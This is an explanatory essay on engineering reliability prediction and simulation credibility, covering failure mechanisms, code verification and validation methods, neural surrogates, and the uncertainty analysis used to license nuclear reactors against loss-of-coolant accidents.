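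Defenders of the handbook answer that it was never meant to forecast failures in the field. Under the US Department of Defense's broader reliability guide, *MIL-HDBK-338B*, engineers use predictions to choose between designs and representative tests to establish whether the equipment meets its requirement. *The history of reliability prediction* (Denson, 1998) says that prediction must be combined with other elements of a reliability programme to be effective. This defence is reasonable when an engineer compares two versions of one circuit, where many of the errors may cancel, but weaker when a buyer compares equipment from different suppliers, as the radio test shows.

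Practice has changed slowly. In *Reliability Guidelines on Failure Rates for Space Electrical, Electromechanical, and Electronic (EEE)*, Kosinski, Schow and colleagues (2024) say it is well known that the handbook gives incorrect failure rates, yet using it is a common way to meet space contracts. They prefer data from orbit, then life tests, then handbooks. They also report that wear-out has historically not been a problem for space electronics, even on 15-year missions, which makes assuming a constant failure rate less unreasonable there.

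Physics of failure would not prevent most failures of electronic equipment. In a breakdown of causes in Electronic Design's *MIL-HDBK-217 vs. HALT/HASS*, wear-out accounts for only 9%. Manufacturing faults account for 15%, software for 9%, and in another 20% of cases nobody could reproduce the fault. Understanding the physical mechanisms can help with some manufacturing faults by showing which defects matter, but it cannot predict software errors.

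### How the analysis goes wrong

The calculation covers only the mechanisms that engineers have listed. The National Research Council concedes that physics of failure requires engineers to understand the mechanisms beforehand or do the research needed to understand them. If they list fatigue but forget corrosion, the part may corrode through even if the crack-growth curve is accurate. Engineers can look for missing mechanisms by running full-scale tests and by examining parts that come back from service.

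An accelerated test can also make parts fail by a different mechanism from the one that would end their life in service. Ordinary tin-lead solder melts at 200 °C, but this does not show how long it will last at 55 °C. The error can be harder to spot when both mechanisms operate in service. Suppose one mechanism, with an activation energy of 0.7 eV, destroys a chip after 1,000 hours at 125 °C, and a second, with an activation energy of 0.3 eV, would take 5,000 hours. Every chip in the oven fails by the first, so the engineers predict a life of 78,000 hours at 55 °C. But cooling to 55 °C slows the second mechanism only 6.5 times, so it destroys the chips in service after about 32,000 hours. Testing at a lower temperature as well might expose this, but it takes longer. An oven at a steady temperature also does not test for the cracking of solder joints as equipment warms and cools.

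Mechanisms can also interact. A corrosion pit can start a crack, and a corrosive environment can make the crack grow faster. In the example above, doubling C halves the life. Separate calculations for corrosion in an unloaded plate and fatigue in dry air would leave out these interactions.

The same problem arises between neighbouring parts. In November 2025, a UPS cargo jet lost its left engine and pylon just after take-off from Louisville. The crash killed 15 people, according to AerospaceNews' *UPS MD-11 Crash Linked to Design Flaw Known to Boeing Since 2011* (2026). Investigators found fatigue cracks in a bearing that attached the pylon to the wing and in the lugs that held the bearing. Boeing had examined an earlier failure of such a joint, and Aviation Week reports that Boeing's safety board concluded that a failed bearing would not make the lugs fail, partly because the analysis showed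 practically no crack growth in the lugs. But if a broken bearing changes the load on the lugs, a growth curve for an intact joint no longer applies.

The inspection schedule left the cracks time to grow. According to FreightWaves' *NTSB links fatigue cracks to fatal crash of UPS cargo jet*, the aircraft had completed 21,043 cycles, and a detailed inspection of the lugs was not due until 29,200. AVweb's guest article *A Systems Safety Look at UPS Flight 2976* says Boeing had gotten the bearing's inspection interval extended from 19,900 cycles to 29,260, although bearings had already failed in service well before 19,900.

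### What a failure model has to supply

Anyone who proposes a mechanistic failure model, whether for a wing, a chip or an AI model, has to supply five things:

| Requirement | Fatigue crack in a plate | Electromigration in a chip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A named cause | Repeated loading extends a crack | Current carries metal atoms out of a wire |
| A measurable driver | Stress range and crack size | Temperature and current density |
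| A rate | Paris law, with C and m from coupons | Arrhenius law, with Eₐ from oven tests |
| A threshold | The crack size at which the largest load breaks the plate | The resistance at which the circuit stops working |
| A warning sign | A crack large enough for inspectors to find | A gradual rise in resistance |

A handbook failure rate gives only the third, with rough adjustments for some of the drivers. An assessor therefore cannot check whether the rate still applies when the design or the environment changes.

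Engineers can sometimes manage without a usable warning sign by retiring the part well before they expect it to fail. The FAA gives landing gear as an example of structure where damage tolerance may be impracticable. The manufacturer may instead test the gear to find its fatigue life and set a fixed replacement time. If the manufacturer understands the load paths, controls production quality and tests a representative specimen, the starting point is to retire the part at a third of the life the specimen reached.

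## Checking a simulation code against mathematics and experiment

The crack calculation in the previous section used a formula for a wide, flat plate. No such formula exists for a bracket with curved edges and several bolt holes, so engineers calculate its stresses with a simulation code. The code divides the part into thousands or millions of small cells, together called a mesh, and replaces the exact equations with arithmetic that links each cell to its neighbours.

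An assessor first checks that the programmers wrote the arithmetic correctly (code verification). The next check is how far the result on a particular mesh lies from the exact solution of the equations (solution verification), and the last is whether the equations describe the physical part (validation). Verification has to come before validation because a wrong equation and a programming mistake may cancel, so that the result matches an experiment it would not match with either error alone.

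Engineers who call a simulation code "verified" seldom mean that anyone has proved it correct. Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch (2003), in *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics*, thought such proofs would probably never exist. They compared verification to building a legal case, in which evidence accumulates. Others hold that verification can be finished, like the proof of a theorem, but only for a fixed version of the code and the options tested. Tools for proving software correct have improved greatly since 2003, but the procedures below are still tests.

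Even mature codes need these tests. Oberkampf and colleagues describe Hatton's seven-year study of more than 100 scientific codes in regular use, in fields from nuclear to aerospace engineering. Hatton concluded that researchers should distrust the results of many of these codes as much as those of an unconfirmed physical experiment.

### Testing the code on an invented problem

One way to test a simulation code is to run it on a problem with a known exact answer, but exact answers exist mostly for simple problems, which may leave parts of the code untested. *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation* (Roy, 2004) gives the example of fluid between two plates, one of them moving. The velocity changes linearly across the gap, so the viscous diffusion term, which is a second derivative, is zero. The code would still pass if a programmer had written that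 term wrongly.

The method of manufactured solutions avoids this by starting from the answer. Suppose a code calculates the steady temperature T across a wall of thickness 1 and conductivity 1. Both faces stay at zero, and something inside the wall generates heat at a rate q, which varies with the position x. The equation is

−d²T/dx² = q.

The tester picks an answer, say T = sin(πx), which is zero at both faces. Differentiating it twice gives the matching heat source, q = π² sin(πx). Given this source, the code should return a temperature of 1 in the middle of the wall. No real wall has to generate heat this way, because the test checks only the mathematics.

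The code cannot differentiate exactly. It estimates the second derivative at each point from the temperatures there and at the two neighbouring points, a distance h away:

d²T/dx² ≈ (T_left − 2T_middle + T_right)/h².

For small h, the error in the result is nearly proportional to h². More generally, the error is about C·hᵖ, where C is a constant and p is the order of accuracy. Here p should be 2, so halving h should divide the error by four. If the error is E₁ on one mesh and E₂ on a mesh twice as coarse, the observed order is

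p = ln(E₂/E₁)/ln 2.

This table gives the error in the mid-wall temperature for a correct code, and for one in which the programmer typed the conductivity as 1.01 instead of 1:

| Cells across the wall | Error, correct code | Error, faulty code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | +5.30% | +4.26% |
| 8 | +1.30% | +0.29% |
| 16 | +0.32% | −0.67% |
| 32 | +0.08% | −0.91% |

The correct code's error falls by a factor of about four each time the cell width is halved, so its observed order is 2. The faulty code's error levels off near −1% as the mesh gets finer. With eight cells, though, the faulty code is closer to the exact answer than the correct code is, so a tester who checked only that the error was small would have preferred it. Roy therefore recommends accepting a code only if its error shrinks at the expected rate, which is a stricter test than asking an expert to judge the output or checking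 that the error is small.

Roy describes the same procedure for two codes that calculate supersonic flow. The testers invented smooth functions for density, velocity and pressure, derived the source terms that would produce them, and ran both codes on five meshes, from 9 × 9 points to 129 × 129. Both codes were about second-order accurate, as they should be. According to Freitas (2010), in *Effective Use of V&V20 Solution Verification Methodology*, unrealistic solutions are often better for this purpose because some terms in a realistic flow are so small that a mistake in them may not show.

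Knupp and Salari tried the method on 21 different coding errors, and Oberkampf and colleagues report that it caught every one that stopped the code from solving its equations correctly. It doesn't catch mistakes that only make the code slower. Testers have to be able to add arbitrary source terms to the code, and they need a new invented problem for each option that changes the equations. Shock waves are difficult because the method relies on smooth solutions.

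Programmers keep changing simulation codes, so they need to repeat the tests. Sandia National Laboratories' *Aria Verification 5 30* (2026) documents nightly tests of a heat-transfer code, which compare its results with exact answers on successively finer meshes.

### Estimating the error on a particular mesh

For a real part, nobody knows the exact solution. Engineers instead run the code on several meshes and estimate the remaining error from how the result changes. Suppose the peak stress beside a bolt hole in the bracket comes out at 184, 196 and 199 MPa on three meshes, each twice as fine as the last. The stress rises by 12 MPa and then by 3, so the observed order is

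p = ln(12/3)/ln 2 = 2.

If this pattern continues, the next refinement will add 3/4 MPa, the one after that 3/16, and so on. These additions sum to 3/(4 − 1) = 1 MPa, so an infinitely fine mesh would give about 200 MPa. This method is called Richardson extrapolation. Richardson first used it, by hand, to calculate the stresses in a masonry dam.

The extrapolated value is itself an estimate, and the true limit could lie on either side of it. Engineers therefore usually report an error band, the grid convergence index (GCI). It multiplies the estimated error by a safety factor and expresses it as a share of the result on the finest mesh:

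GCI = 1.25 × (3/199)/(2² − 1) ≈ 0.6%.

This is about 1.25 MPa on either side of 199. The factor of 1.25 applies to studies with at least three meshes where the observed order matches the expected one. With only two meshes, engineers have to assume the order, and the recommended factor is 3, which would give 1.5%.

Some researchers report only the difference between solutions on two meshes, which can be very misleading. In an example from Roy, a 5% difference implies an error of 0.7% for a third-order method when the second mesh is twice as fine as the first, but 9.1% for a first-order method when it is 1.5 times as fine.

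Real studies usually match theory less closely than the bracket example does. In the NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial on a NASA website, three meshes, from coarsest to finest, give 0.96178, 0.96854 and 0.97050 for the share of pressure that an air inlet recovers. The observed order of convergence is 1.79 instead of the theoretical 2, probably because of factors such as stretched cells, shocks and the turbulence model. The extrapolated value is 0.9713 and the GCI is 0.1%.

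The factor of 1.25 is meant to give about 95% confidence, but experts disagree about how much it provides. Roy cites two studies in which it worked well, one of them on the finer meshes. Xing and Stern, in *Factors of Safety for Richardson Extrapolation*, object that the GCI can be unreasonably small. For example, if the coarsest mesh for the bracket had given 175 MPa instead of 184, the observed order would have been 2.8 and the GCI would have halved to 0.3%, even though the meshes would have agreed less well.

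Many engineers lack the computing resources for a proper mesh-refinement study. According to Lockard (2010), the computation for a three-dimensional flow that changes with time grows as the fourth power of the refinement. With three meshes, each twice as fine as the last, the finest would therefore take 256 times as much computing as the coarsest. Most flow calculations already use meshes near the limit of their users' computing resources.

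Even a perfect mesh study cannot show that a code's equations describe the physics correctly. Diskin, Thomas, Rumsey and colleagues (2015), in *Grid Convergence for Turbulent Flows*, ran three widely used aerospace codes on ever finer meshes around a wing section, and the results appeared to converge to the same limit. This agreement is good evidence that the programming is sound. But all three codes used the same turbulence model, so they would have agreed even if that model described real air badly.

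### Comparing the simulation with an experiment

Now suppose that engineers build the bracket, load it and measure a stress of 190 MPa beside the bolt hole. A standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), which Freitas helped to write, sets out how to compare such a measurement, D, with the simulation, S. ASME wrote it for fluid flow and heat transfer, but the arithmetic works equally well for stress. The difference is

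E = S − D = 199 − 190 = 9 MPa.

Some of this may come from wrong equations, which is the model error that engineers want to find. The rest comes from the mesh, from inputs such as the load and the bracket's thickness, and from the strain gauges. Engineers don't know these other errors, but they can estimate how large each is likely to be, as a standard deviation. Suppose the numerical uncertainty is 1 MPa, which is cautious given the mesh study, the input uncertainty is 4 and the measurement uncertainty is 3. If the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is

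√(1² + 4² + 3²) = √26 ≈ 5.1 MPa.

Two standard deviations are 10.2 MPa, so the difference of 9 MPa is within that range. The model error probably lies between about −1 and 19 MPa (9 ± 10.2), with about 95% confidence if the errors are roughly normal and the engineers have estimated the uncertainties well.

The range includes zero, so the experiment has not shown that the equations are wrong. It has not shown that they are right either, because the calculated stress could be 19 MPa too high. The comparison supports using the model for this bracket under this load if the designer needs the stress to within 20 MPa, but it doesn't establish whether the model is accurate to within 10 MPa.

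A poor experiment makes it easier for a model to pass. If the measurement uncertainty were 10 MPa instead of 3, the combined uncertainty would be 10.8 MPa, and a difference of 20 MPa would be within two standard deviations. If the engineers instead reduced the input and measurement uncertainties to 1 MPa each, the combined uncertainty would be 1.7 MPa, and the same difference of 9 MPa would clearly indicate a model error. An assessor therefore needs to see the uncertainties, not just a statement that simulation and experiment "agree".

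Engineers differ on whether validation includes judging if a simulation agrees well enough with experiment. The National Research Council's *Model Validation and Prediction* (2012) includes that judgement in its definition, with a tolerance that depends on the model's intended use. Oberkampf and colleagues prefer to limit validation to measuring the difference, and to decide separately whether it is acceptable. Under either definition, the tolerance is more credible if the engineers set it before the experiment.

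Easterling (2001), in *Measuring the Predictive Capability of Computational Methods*, argues that validation should use experiments to measure how large a model's prediction errors are, and then infer how large they could be in conditions that nobody can test, rather than give a yes-or-no outcome. Easterling also argues that passing a test does not make a model a substitute for nature. Running the code thousands of times with varied inputs shows how uncertain inputs affect the result, but it cannot replace these experiments because every run uses the same equations.

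### From single effects to whole systems

Experiments on complete systems are expensive, and when a simulation disagrees with one, it can be hard to tell which equation is wrong. Engineers therefore test simulations at several levels, much as they test both material coupons and whole wings. Oberkampf and colleagues describe four levels: unit problems with a single physical process, benchmark cases that combine a few, subsystems, and the complete system.

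Nuclear engineers call the lower-level experiments separate-effects tests. One might measure how water boils in a single heated channel, where the experimenters can control the conditions closely. An integral-effects test might use a scaled-down model of the whole cooling circuit to find out how boiling, pumps and pipes affect one another. ONR wants evidence from both kinds of test. Even when a code agrees well with an integral test, engineers still need to validate its modelling of the important processes separately, because errors in two of them may have cancelled out.

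Engineers often use a phenomena identification and ranking table to decide which experiments they need. A group of experts lists the physical processes that could matter in a given accident, ranks their importance, and assesses how well the code and the existing experiments cover each. ONR warns inspectors that such scores are partly subjective. The experts can also miss a process, just as engineers can miss a failure mechanism. Oberkampf and colleagues note that if an experiment reveals an unknown process of high importance, the engineers may have to revise the whole validation plan.

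Some effects also change with size, so engineers have to show that a small experiment still reproduces the processes that matter in the full-size plant. A half-scale tank, for example, has a quarter of the surface area and an eighth of the volume of the original, so it has twice as much surface per litre of water and loses heat faster.

How much engineers can infer from one level to the next depends on the physics. According to Oberkampf and colleagues, the inference can be very strong for smooth flow of a single fluid but is commonly weak for turbulent combustion and fracture.

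### Calibration and blind prediction

The analysts could also have removed the 9 MPa difference by calibrating the model. The stiffness of a bolted joint is hard to know in advance, so they could have adjusted it until the calculated stress was 190 MPa. Structural engineers do this routinely, and it may well improve the model. But the analysts would then have used the measurement to set the stiffness, so they couldn't also use it to test the model.

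Calibration can also hide a wrong equation. Suppose analysts use a model without air resistance to predict how long a basketball takes to fall. From 20 metres, a ball with a terminal speed of 21 metres per second takes 2.17 seconds, but the model predicts 2.02. The analysts calibrate the model by lowering gravity from 9.8 to 8.5 m/s², and it then matches the measured time. For a drop of 100 metres, the calibrated model predicts 4.9 seconds, but the ball takes 6.2. A second measurement from a greater height would have revealed the error.

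The National Research Council uses falling balls to show that even a model with air resistance has an uncertain domain of validity. In its example, analysts calibrate the model on a basketball, a baseball and a bowling ball dropped from up to 60 metres, and want to predict the fall of a softball from 100 metres. The softball's size and density lie between those of the other balls, which is some reason to trust the model. But its surface is different, and none of the other balls was dropped from that height. The Council says it is an open question how to widen the prediction's uncertainty to account for these differences.

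Blind prediction is the best protection against accidental calibration, because the analysts have no measurement to adjust the model to. It is rare, so assessors usually have to rely on records. ONR accepts that analysts may have good reasons to tune a method or disregard some data, but expects them to document those reasons.

### Random variation and lack of knowledge

The bracket's input uncertainty of 4 MPa could have two different causes. Brackets vary in thickness because of how the factory makes them, and more measurements would describe this variation better without reducing it. Engineers call this aleatory uncertainty. The stiffness of the joint may be much the same in every bracket, but nobody has measured it. This is epistemic uncertainty, and an experiment could reduce it.

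Treating a fixed but unknown quantity as if it varied randomly can give a false picture of the risk. Suppose the stress limit is 210 MPa, and the true stress is either 190 MPa in every bracket or 220 MPa in every bracket, depending on an unknown stiffness. If analysts assume that the stiffness varies randomly from bracket to bracket, with each value equally likely, they will predict that half of the brackets exceed the limit, when either all of them do or none do. They will also calculate a 25% chance that two given brackets are both overstressed, when the chance is 50%. An operator who relied on those two brackets to back each other up would therefore underestimate the risk.

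Lack of knowledge matters most when engineers use a model outside its domain of validity. Oberkampf and colleagues say that most engineering design stays within the conditions that experiments have covered, but the design of a new deep-water oil platform may fall partly outside them. Predictions for many high-consequence systems fall entirely outside them, because nobody can run a closely related experiment. Their examples include reactors under failure conditions and underground stores for nuclear waste. Even a large set of good experiments may not have tested how the physical processes interact under those conditions.

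### The objection from the earth sciences

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argued that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system, because natural systems are open and the modeller never has all of the inputs. A model of groundwater, for example, needs the properties of rock between the boreholes, where nobody has measured them. If the model fails to match an observation, one of these assumed values may be wrong rather than the equations. If it does match, a different model might have matched equally well, or two errors may have cancelled. Oreskes and colleagues concluded that observations can partly confirm a model but can never establish that it is true.

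Oberkampf and colleagues agree that tests can only disprove a model of physics, but they argue that engineers do not need absolute truth. They use "validation" to mean determining how accurately a model represents the real world for its intended uses, which requires only a statistically meaningful comparison with measurements.

The reply is convincing when the intended use resembles the experiments. It can even work for an open natural system if forecasters can compare enough predictions with outcomes. The National Research Council gives the example of daily maximum temperatures in Norman, Oklahoma. The US National Weather Service's forecast for the next day was within 6 °F of the actual temperature 90% of the time, while a forecast that tomorrow will be the same as today was within 14 °F equally often. This comparison shows that the official forecast is useful, and how far to trust it, without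 requiring a perfect model of the atmosphere.

The reply is much weaker for a waste store that has to stay sealed for thousands of years. Stating the intended use precisely doesn't help if nobody can observe the system in that use. Engineers then have to argue that the same physical processes will dominate, and they still face the objection that a different model might fit the existing data equally well.

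### The ASME and NASA standards

ASME's standards cover most of the procedures above. ASME's *Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification Terminology in Computational Modeling and Simulation* (2022) defines the terms, and its next edition is due in 2027. ASME (2026) lists separate standards for solid mechanics (VVUQ 10) and for fluid flow and heat transfer (VVUQ 20). VVUQ 20 contains the comparison method used for the bracket. VVUQ 30.1 covers scaled-down experiments for nuclear plants. VVUQ 40, for medical devices, bases the amount of evidence needed on how heavily a decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be.

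NASA began writing its own standard after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. The current version is the *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024). According to Validas' *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, a software vendor's guide, the standard has 43 mandatory requirements and rates models on scales from 0, for insufficient evidence, to 4. A model reaches level 4 for validation only if all its outputs compare favourably with data from the real system. The accompanying handbook, which NASA (2026) revised in February, assesses verification and validation separately from other matters, such as where the input data came from and how robust the results are. A model can therefore score well on one of these and badly on another, and a single label such as "validated" would not show an assessor the difference.

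### Neural networks as fast stand-ins

A detailed simulation can take hours or days, and an uncertainty analysis may need thousands of runs, so engineers increasingly train a neural network, called a surrogate, to imitate the simulation code. They run the code for a range of inputs and train the network to reproduce the results. The trained network then produces a result in a fraction of a second. It may replace the whole simulation or only a slow part, such as the calculation of how a material deforms.

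Surrogates predate the current interest in neural networks. The National Research Council describes one that analysts fitted to just 20 runs of the falling bowling ball simulation. They used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that interpolates between known results and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, which grows with distance from those results. An ordinary neural network gives no such estimate, so engineers have to measure its errors.

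They can do this by running the original code on inputs that they did not use in training. Suppose they draw 3,000 inputs at random from the range they care about, and the network's result is always within 2 MPa of the code's. By the 3/n rule from the first section, they can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of inputs drawn in the same way would give an error above 2 MPa. This bound does not apply to inputs outside the range. Random inputs may also miss a small region around a cliff edge, where a network may smooth over a sudden change, so engineers should run extra cases there.

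If the network calculates the temperature or stress at every point, engineers can also insert its output into the original equations and check how closely they balance. Roy recommends this check for simulation codes that approach their answer in repeated steps. It doesn't require another full simulation, and it can reveal errors such as predicted temperatures that imply heat appearing from nowhere.

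The surrogate's error then becomes another term in the comparison with experiment. If its standard deviation is 2 MPa, the combined uncertainty for the bracket rises from 5.1 to √(26 + 4) ≈ 5.5 MPa. A surrogate also reproduces the errors of the code it approximates, so even one that matched the code exactly would predict 199 MPa for a bracket in which the strain gauges measured 190.

Standards for trained neural networks are at an early stage. ASME lists none for machine learning, though the trade magazine Machine Design reports that one is in development. NASA's handbook now includes guidance on applying the agency's standard to AI models.

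Engineers can nevertheless check a surrogate thoroughly because they can get the right answer without the network. They can run the original code on any input they choose, and for some inputs they can build the part and measure the stress beside the bolt hole with a strain gauge. They could check a large language model the same way if it were used only to predict that stress. But much of the advice people ask these models for can't be checked this way, because no code calculates the right answer and no instrument measures it.

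## Licensing a reactor on a realistic calculation

Engineers could load the bracket in the previous section and measure the stress beside its bolt hole, but a reactor operator has to calculate how hot the fuel would get if a pipe burst, and convince the regulator. In the United States, the regulator is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Until the 1980s the NRC relied on pessimistic assumptions that it prescribed. Since 1988 its rules have also allowed realistic calculations, provided the operator works out how wrong they could be, an approach called best estimate plus uncertainty.

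### A burst pipe and the limits on the fuel

In a pressurised water reactor, pumps drive water through the core at around 300 °C, under a pressure more than 150 times atmospheric that keeps it from boiling. The fuel is uranium oxide pellets stacked inside thin zirconium-alloy tubes, called cladding. If a large pipe breaks, the pressure collapses, and most of the water turns to steam and escapes. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay in the fuel still produces about 6% of full power at first, and more than 1% an hour later.

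Emergency systems then refill the vessel. Tanks of water under gas pressure, called accumulators, empty into the reactor once its pressure drops far enough, and pumps take over afterwards. The cladding temperature first peaks within seconds, during the blowdown, when heat stored in the pellets reaches cladding that has lost its cooling water. The cladding heats up again while the emergency water is still rising through the core, a stage called reflood.

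Hot zirconium reacts with steam. The reaction gives off heat and hydrogen and makes the cladding brittle, so that it may shatter when cold water arrives, and a heap of rubble is harder to cool than upright rods. The US rule is 10 CFR 50.46, whose current text is in eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*. It sets three numerical limits on the calculated accident:

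- The cladding may not exceed 2,200 °F (1,204 °C).
- Oxidation may not consume more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point.
- The reaction may not produce more than 1% of the hydrogen that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted.

The core must also keep a shape that water can cool, and the cooling must last as long as the decay heat requires. Operators have to calculate the effects of enough pipe breaks, of different sizes and in different places, to be confident that they have included the worst. The largest is a complete break of the biggest pipe, with water pouring out of both ends.

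### Prescribed pessimism

Operators may still use the older method, which the NRC set out in Appendix K to its reactor regulations in 1974, after public hearings. Appendix K requires analysts to assume 1.2 times the decay heat given in the industry standard of the time, and to treat much of the emergency water that arrives during the blowdown as lost through the break. Once the cladding has dried out during this phase, they may not assume that efficient boiling resumes before the phase ends, even if the code calculates that it would.

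*Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins* (Boyack, Duffey et al., 1988) describes an early study of how much such assumptions matter. The analysts began with a full set of pessimistic assumptions and removed five, one after another. These concerned the heat from the metal-steam reaction, the decay heat, the lost emergency water, and two aspects of how water and steam separate above the core. The calculated reflood peak fell by about 700 °F, while the blowdown peak hardly changed. The total reduction does not depend on the order of removal, but each assumption's share of it does, because cooler cladding also reacts less with steam.

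An Appendix K calculation therefore has a large margin built in, but its result doesn't show how large. The margin also costs money. Boyack and colleagues list what operators might gain by demonstrating the margin, including higher power, longer fuel cycles and more energy from each fuel rod.

Under the realistic method, analysts have to compare their calculation with experiments, estimate its uncertainty, and show a "high level of probability" of staying within the limits, which NRC guidance proposes to set at 95%. An operator who uses the method to raise a plant's power replaces a large margin of unknown size with a smaller one of known size, so a mistake in the uncertainty estimate matters more.

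### The 14 steps of CSAU

To support the 1988 rule, the NRC and its contractors developed a procedure called Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty (CSAU) and demonstrated it on a Westinghouse reactor with four cooling loops. In steps 1 to 6, analysts establish what the simulation code has to calculate and whether it can. In steps 7 to 10, they measure the errors in its calculations. In steps 11 to 14, they use those errors to estimate the uncertainty in the code's predictions for the plant.

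| Step | What the analysts do | In the Westinghouse demonstration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Specify the accident | A large break in a cold leg, a pipe that returns cooled water to the vessel |
| 2 | Choose the plant | A four-loop reactor with fuel rods in 17 × 17 bundles |
| 3 | List and rank the physical processes | Six ranked as important |
| 4 | Freeze the code | TRAC-PF1/MOD1, version 14.3 |
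| 5 | Assemble its documents | Manuals, and the source and accuracy of each built-in formula |
| 6 | Decide whether the code is applicable | Yes, but it had no model of dissolved nitrogen |
| 7 | Choose experiments to test it against | Separate-effects and integral tests |
| 8 | Choose the plant mesh | The same approach as for the experiments |
| 9 | Measure the code's accuracy | Biases and ranges for the important inputs |
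| 10 | Measure the effect of scale | An error that changed with the size of the rig |
| 11 | Quantify the plant's uncertain starting state | Fuel properties that vary with age and manufacture |
| 12 | Vary the inputs in the plant calculation | 184 calculated temperatures |
| 13 | Combine the uncertainties and biases | 50,000 random samples, plus five separate corrections |
| 14 | State the total uncertainty | A mean and a 95% value for each temperature peak |

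The ranking in step 3, a phenomena table like those in the previous section, limits the work to the important processes, because quantifying the uncertainty of every process would take too many resources. The experts' list of important processes included the flow through the break, the heat stored in the fuel, steam binding, in which steam leaving the core holds back the water entering it, and bypass, in which emergency water flows around the top of the vessel and out of the break without reaching the core. If the experts rank a process too low, the total leaves out its uncertainty.

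The analysts freeze the code because, if someone changed it after the comparisons with experiment, the conclusions would apply to an earlier version.

Step 8 compensates for a weakness of these codes, which divide a reactor into fairly large volumes and rely on fitted formulas for quantities such as the rate of heat transfer from the cladding to steam. The mesh studies in the previous section require engineers to refine a mesh until the answer stops changing, which is rarely practical with these codes. If analysts use the same kind of mesh for the experiments and the plant, the errors they measure against experiment at least include the effect of the coarse mesh.

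### From small rigs to a full-size plant

Most of the experiments used rigs much smaller than a reactor, and no single rig can shrink every process in proportion. In the bypass problem, for example, steam blows upwards through the gap that emergency water has to fall down. If the outcome depends on the balance between the steam's momentum and the water's weight, the steam speed should vary with the square root of the rig's size, so a 1/15-scale rig needs steam at about a quarter of the plant's speed. But the drops of water do not become 15 times smaller, because surface tension determines their size, so they are too large relative to the rig's gap even when the balance of momentum and weight is right.

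The demonstration had data on bypass from rigs at 1/15, 2/15 and 1/5 scale, and from a full-scale German facility. According to Boyack and colleagues, TRAC calculated too much water reaching the bottom of the vessel in the small rigs and too little at full scale. An analyst with data from only the small rigs would have concluded that the code was optimistic and corrected it in the wrong direction. With the full-scale data, the team could lower the calculated reflood peaks by 34 °F.

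Analysts treated results from integral tests only as supporting evidence. A code that predicts the peak temperature in a small rig to within a known error may have a different error in the plant. The tests can still reveal that an important process is missing from the code, and they help check whether the uncertainty calculated for the plant is plausible.

### The result of the demonstration

The team varied seven important inputs for the blowdown peak, among them the power of the hottest rod, how well the fuel conducts heat and how fast water leaves through the break. It ran TRAC with one to four inputs changed at a time and fitted a simple formula, called a response surface, to the calculated temperatures. This is an early example of the surrogates described in the previous section. Sampling the formula 50,000 times gave a mean and a 95% value for each peak. The team then added corrections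 for five effects that the sampling had left out:

| Cladding temperature (°F) | Blowdown peak | First reflood peak | Second reflood peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean from sampling | 1,162 | 978 | 758 |
| 95% value from sampling | 1,447 | 1,399 | 1,336 |
| Separate corrections | +110 | +84 | +236 |
| Mean, corrected | 1,272 | 1,062 | 994 |
| 95% value, corrected | 1,557 | 1,483 | 1,572 |

The highest 95% value, 1,572 °F, is 628 °F below the limit. Without the corrections, it would have come from the blowdown, which was the hottest phase when only sampling was used. The corrections added a net 236 °F to the second reflood peak. The two largest were 160 °F for a heat-transfer formula that the programmers had built into the code in a non-conservative way, and 106 °F for steam binding, which the code modelled poorly. Smaller corrections partly offset these. Developers could fix both defects,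 so a better code would have shown more margin in the same plant.

The NRC's independent experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, endorsed the method in *Code Scaling, Applicability, and Uncertainty (CSAU) Methodology for Determination of Uncertainty* (1989). One member, Harold Lewis, added a dissenting comment that the committee had been too charitable. Lewis wrote that "sensitivity is not uncertainty." Varying an input shows how much the answer changes, but estimating the likely error also requires knowing how uncertain the input is. Comparison with experiments would help, but developers had used experiments to improve the codes, so the error in other circumstances remained unknown. Lewis wanted to know the chance that the real temperature would be 100 °F above the calculated one.

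Lewis was partly right. The team did take the ranges of several inputs from experiments, and the full-scale bypass tests measured an error that matters directly to the plant. But a 95% value also depends on how the inputs are distributed within their ranges, and the team assumed that every value was equally likely because the literature gave no reason to prefer another distribution.

### Why 59 runs are enough

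Fitting a response surface becomes laborious as the number of inputs grows, so analysts have since turned to a simpler method based on a formula by the statistician Wilks. They give every uncertain input a range and a distribution, draw a random value for each, run the code and record the peak temperature. They do this 59 times and take the highest result as the bound.

The number follows from the same reasoning as the 29 coupons for a distribution-free B-basis value, with 95% in place of 90%. Let T₉₅ be the temperature that 95% of all possible runs stay below. The highest of N runs is too low only if they all fall below T₉₅, so the condition is

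0.95ᴺ ≤ 0.05, so N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4.

With 59 runs, the highest result is therefore a 95/95 tolerance bound, meaning that with 95% confidence it is above at least 95% of the population. The required number of runs doesn't depend on the number of uncertain inputs, so 59 are enough for seven inputs or for 70. *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools*, an article from Sandia National Laboratories, attributes the method's popularity to its simplicity and its fit with existing regulation.

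The rule limits three quantities, however: temperature, oxidation and hydrogen. Suppose the analysts take the highest value of each from the same set of runs and claim that at least 95% of possible accidents stay below all three at once. Some accidents would be hotter than the highest calculated temperature, others would oxidise the cladding more, and others would produce more hydrogen. Together these must make up no more than 5% of the population. In the least favourable case, a different run sets each maximum, and the calculation becomes the same as requiring at least three of the N runs to fall in the worst 5%. The chance of getting only zero, one or two there has to be at most 5%:

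0.95ᴺ + N(0.05)(0.95)ᴺ⁻¹ + [N(N − 1)/2](0.05)²(0.95)ᴺ⁻² ≤ 0.05.

The left-hand side falls from 5.14% at N = 123 to 4.95% at N = 124, so three outputs need 124 runs. Two outputs need 93. If the three quantities always rose and fell together, the same run would produce all three maximums and 59 runs would be enough, but the formula does not assume this.

### How far to trust the bound

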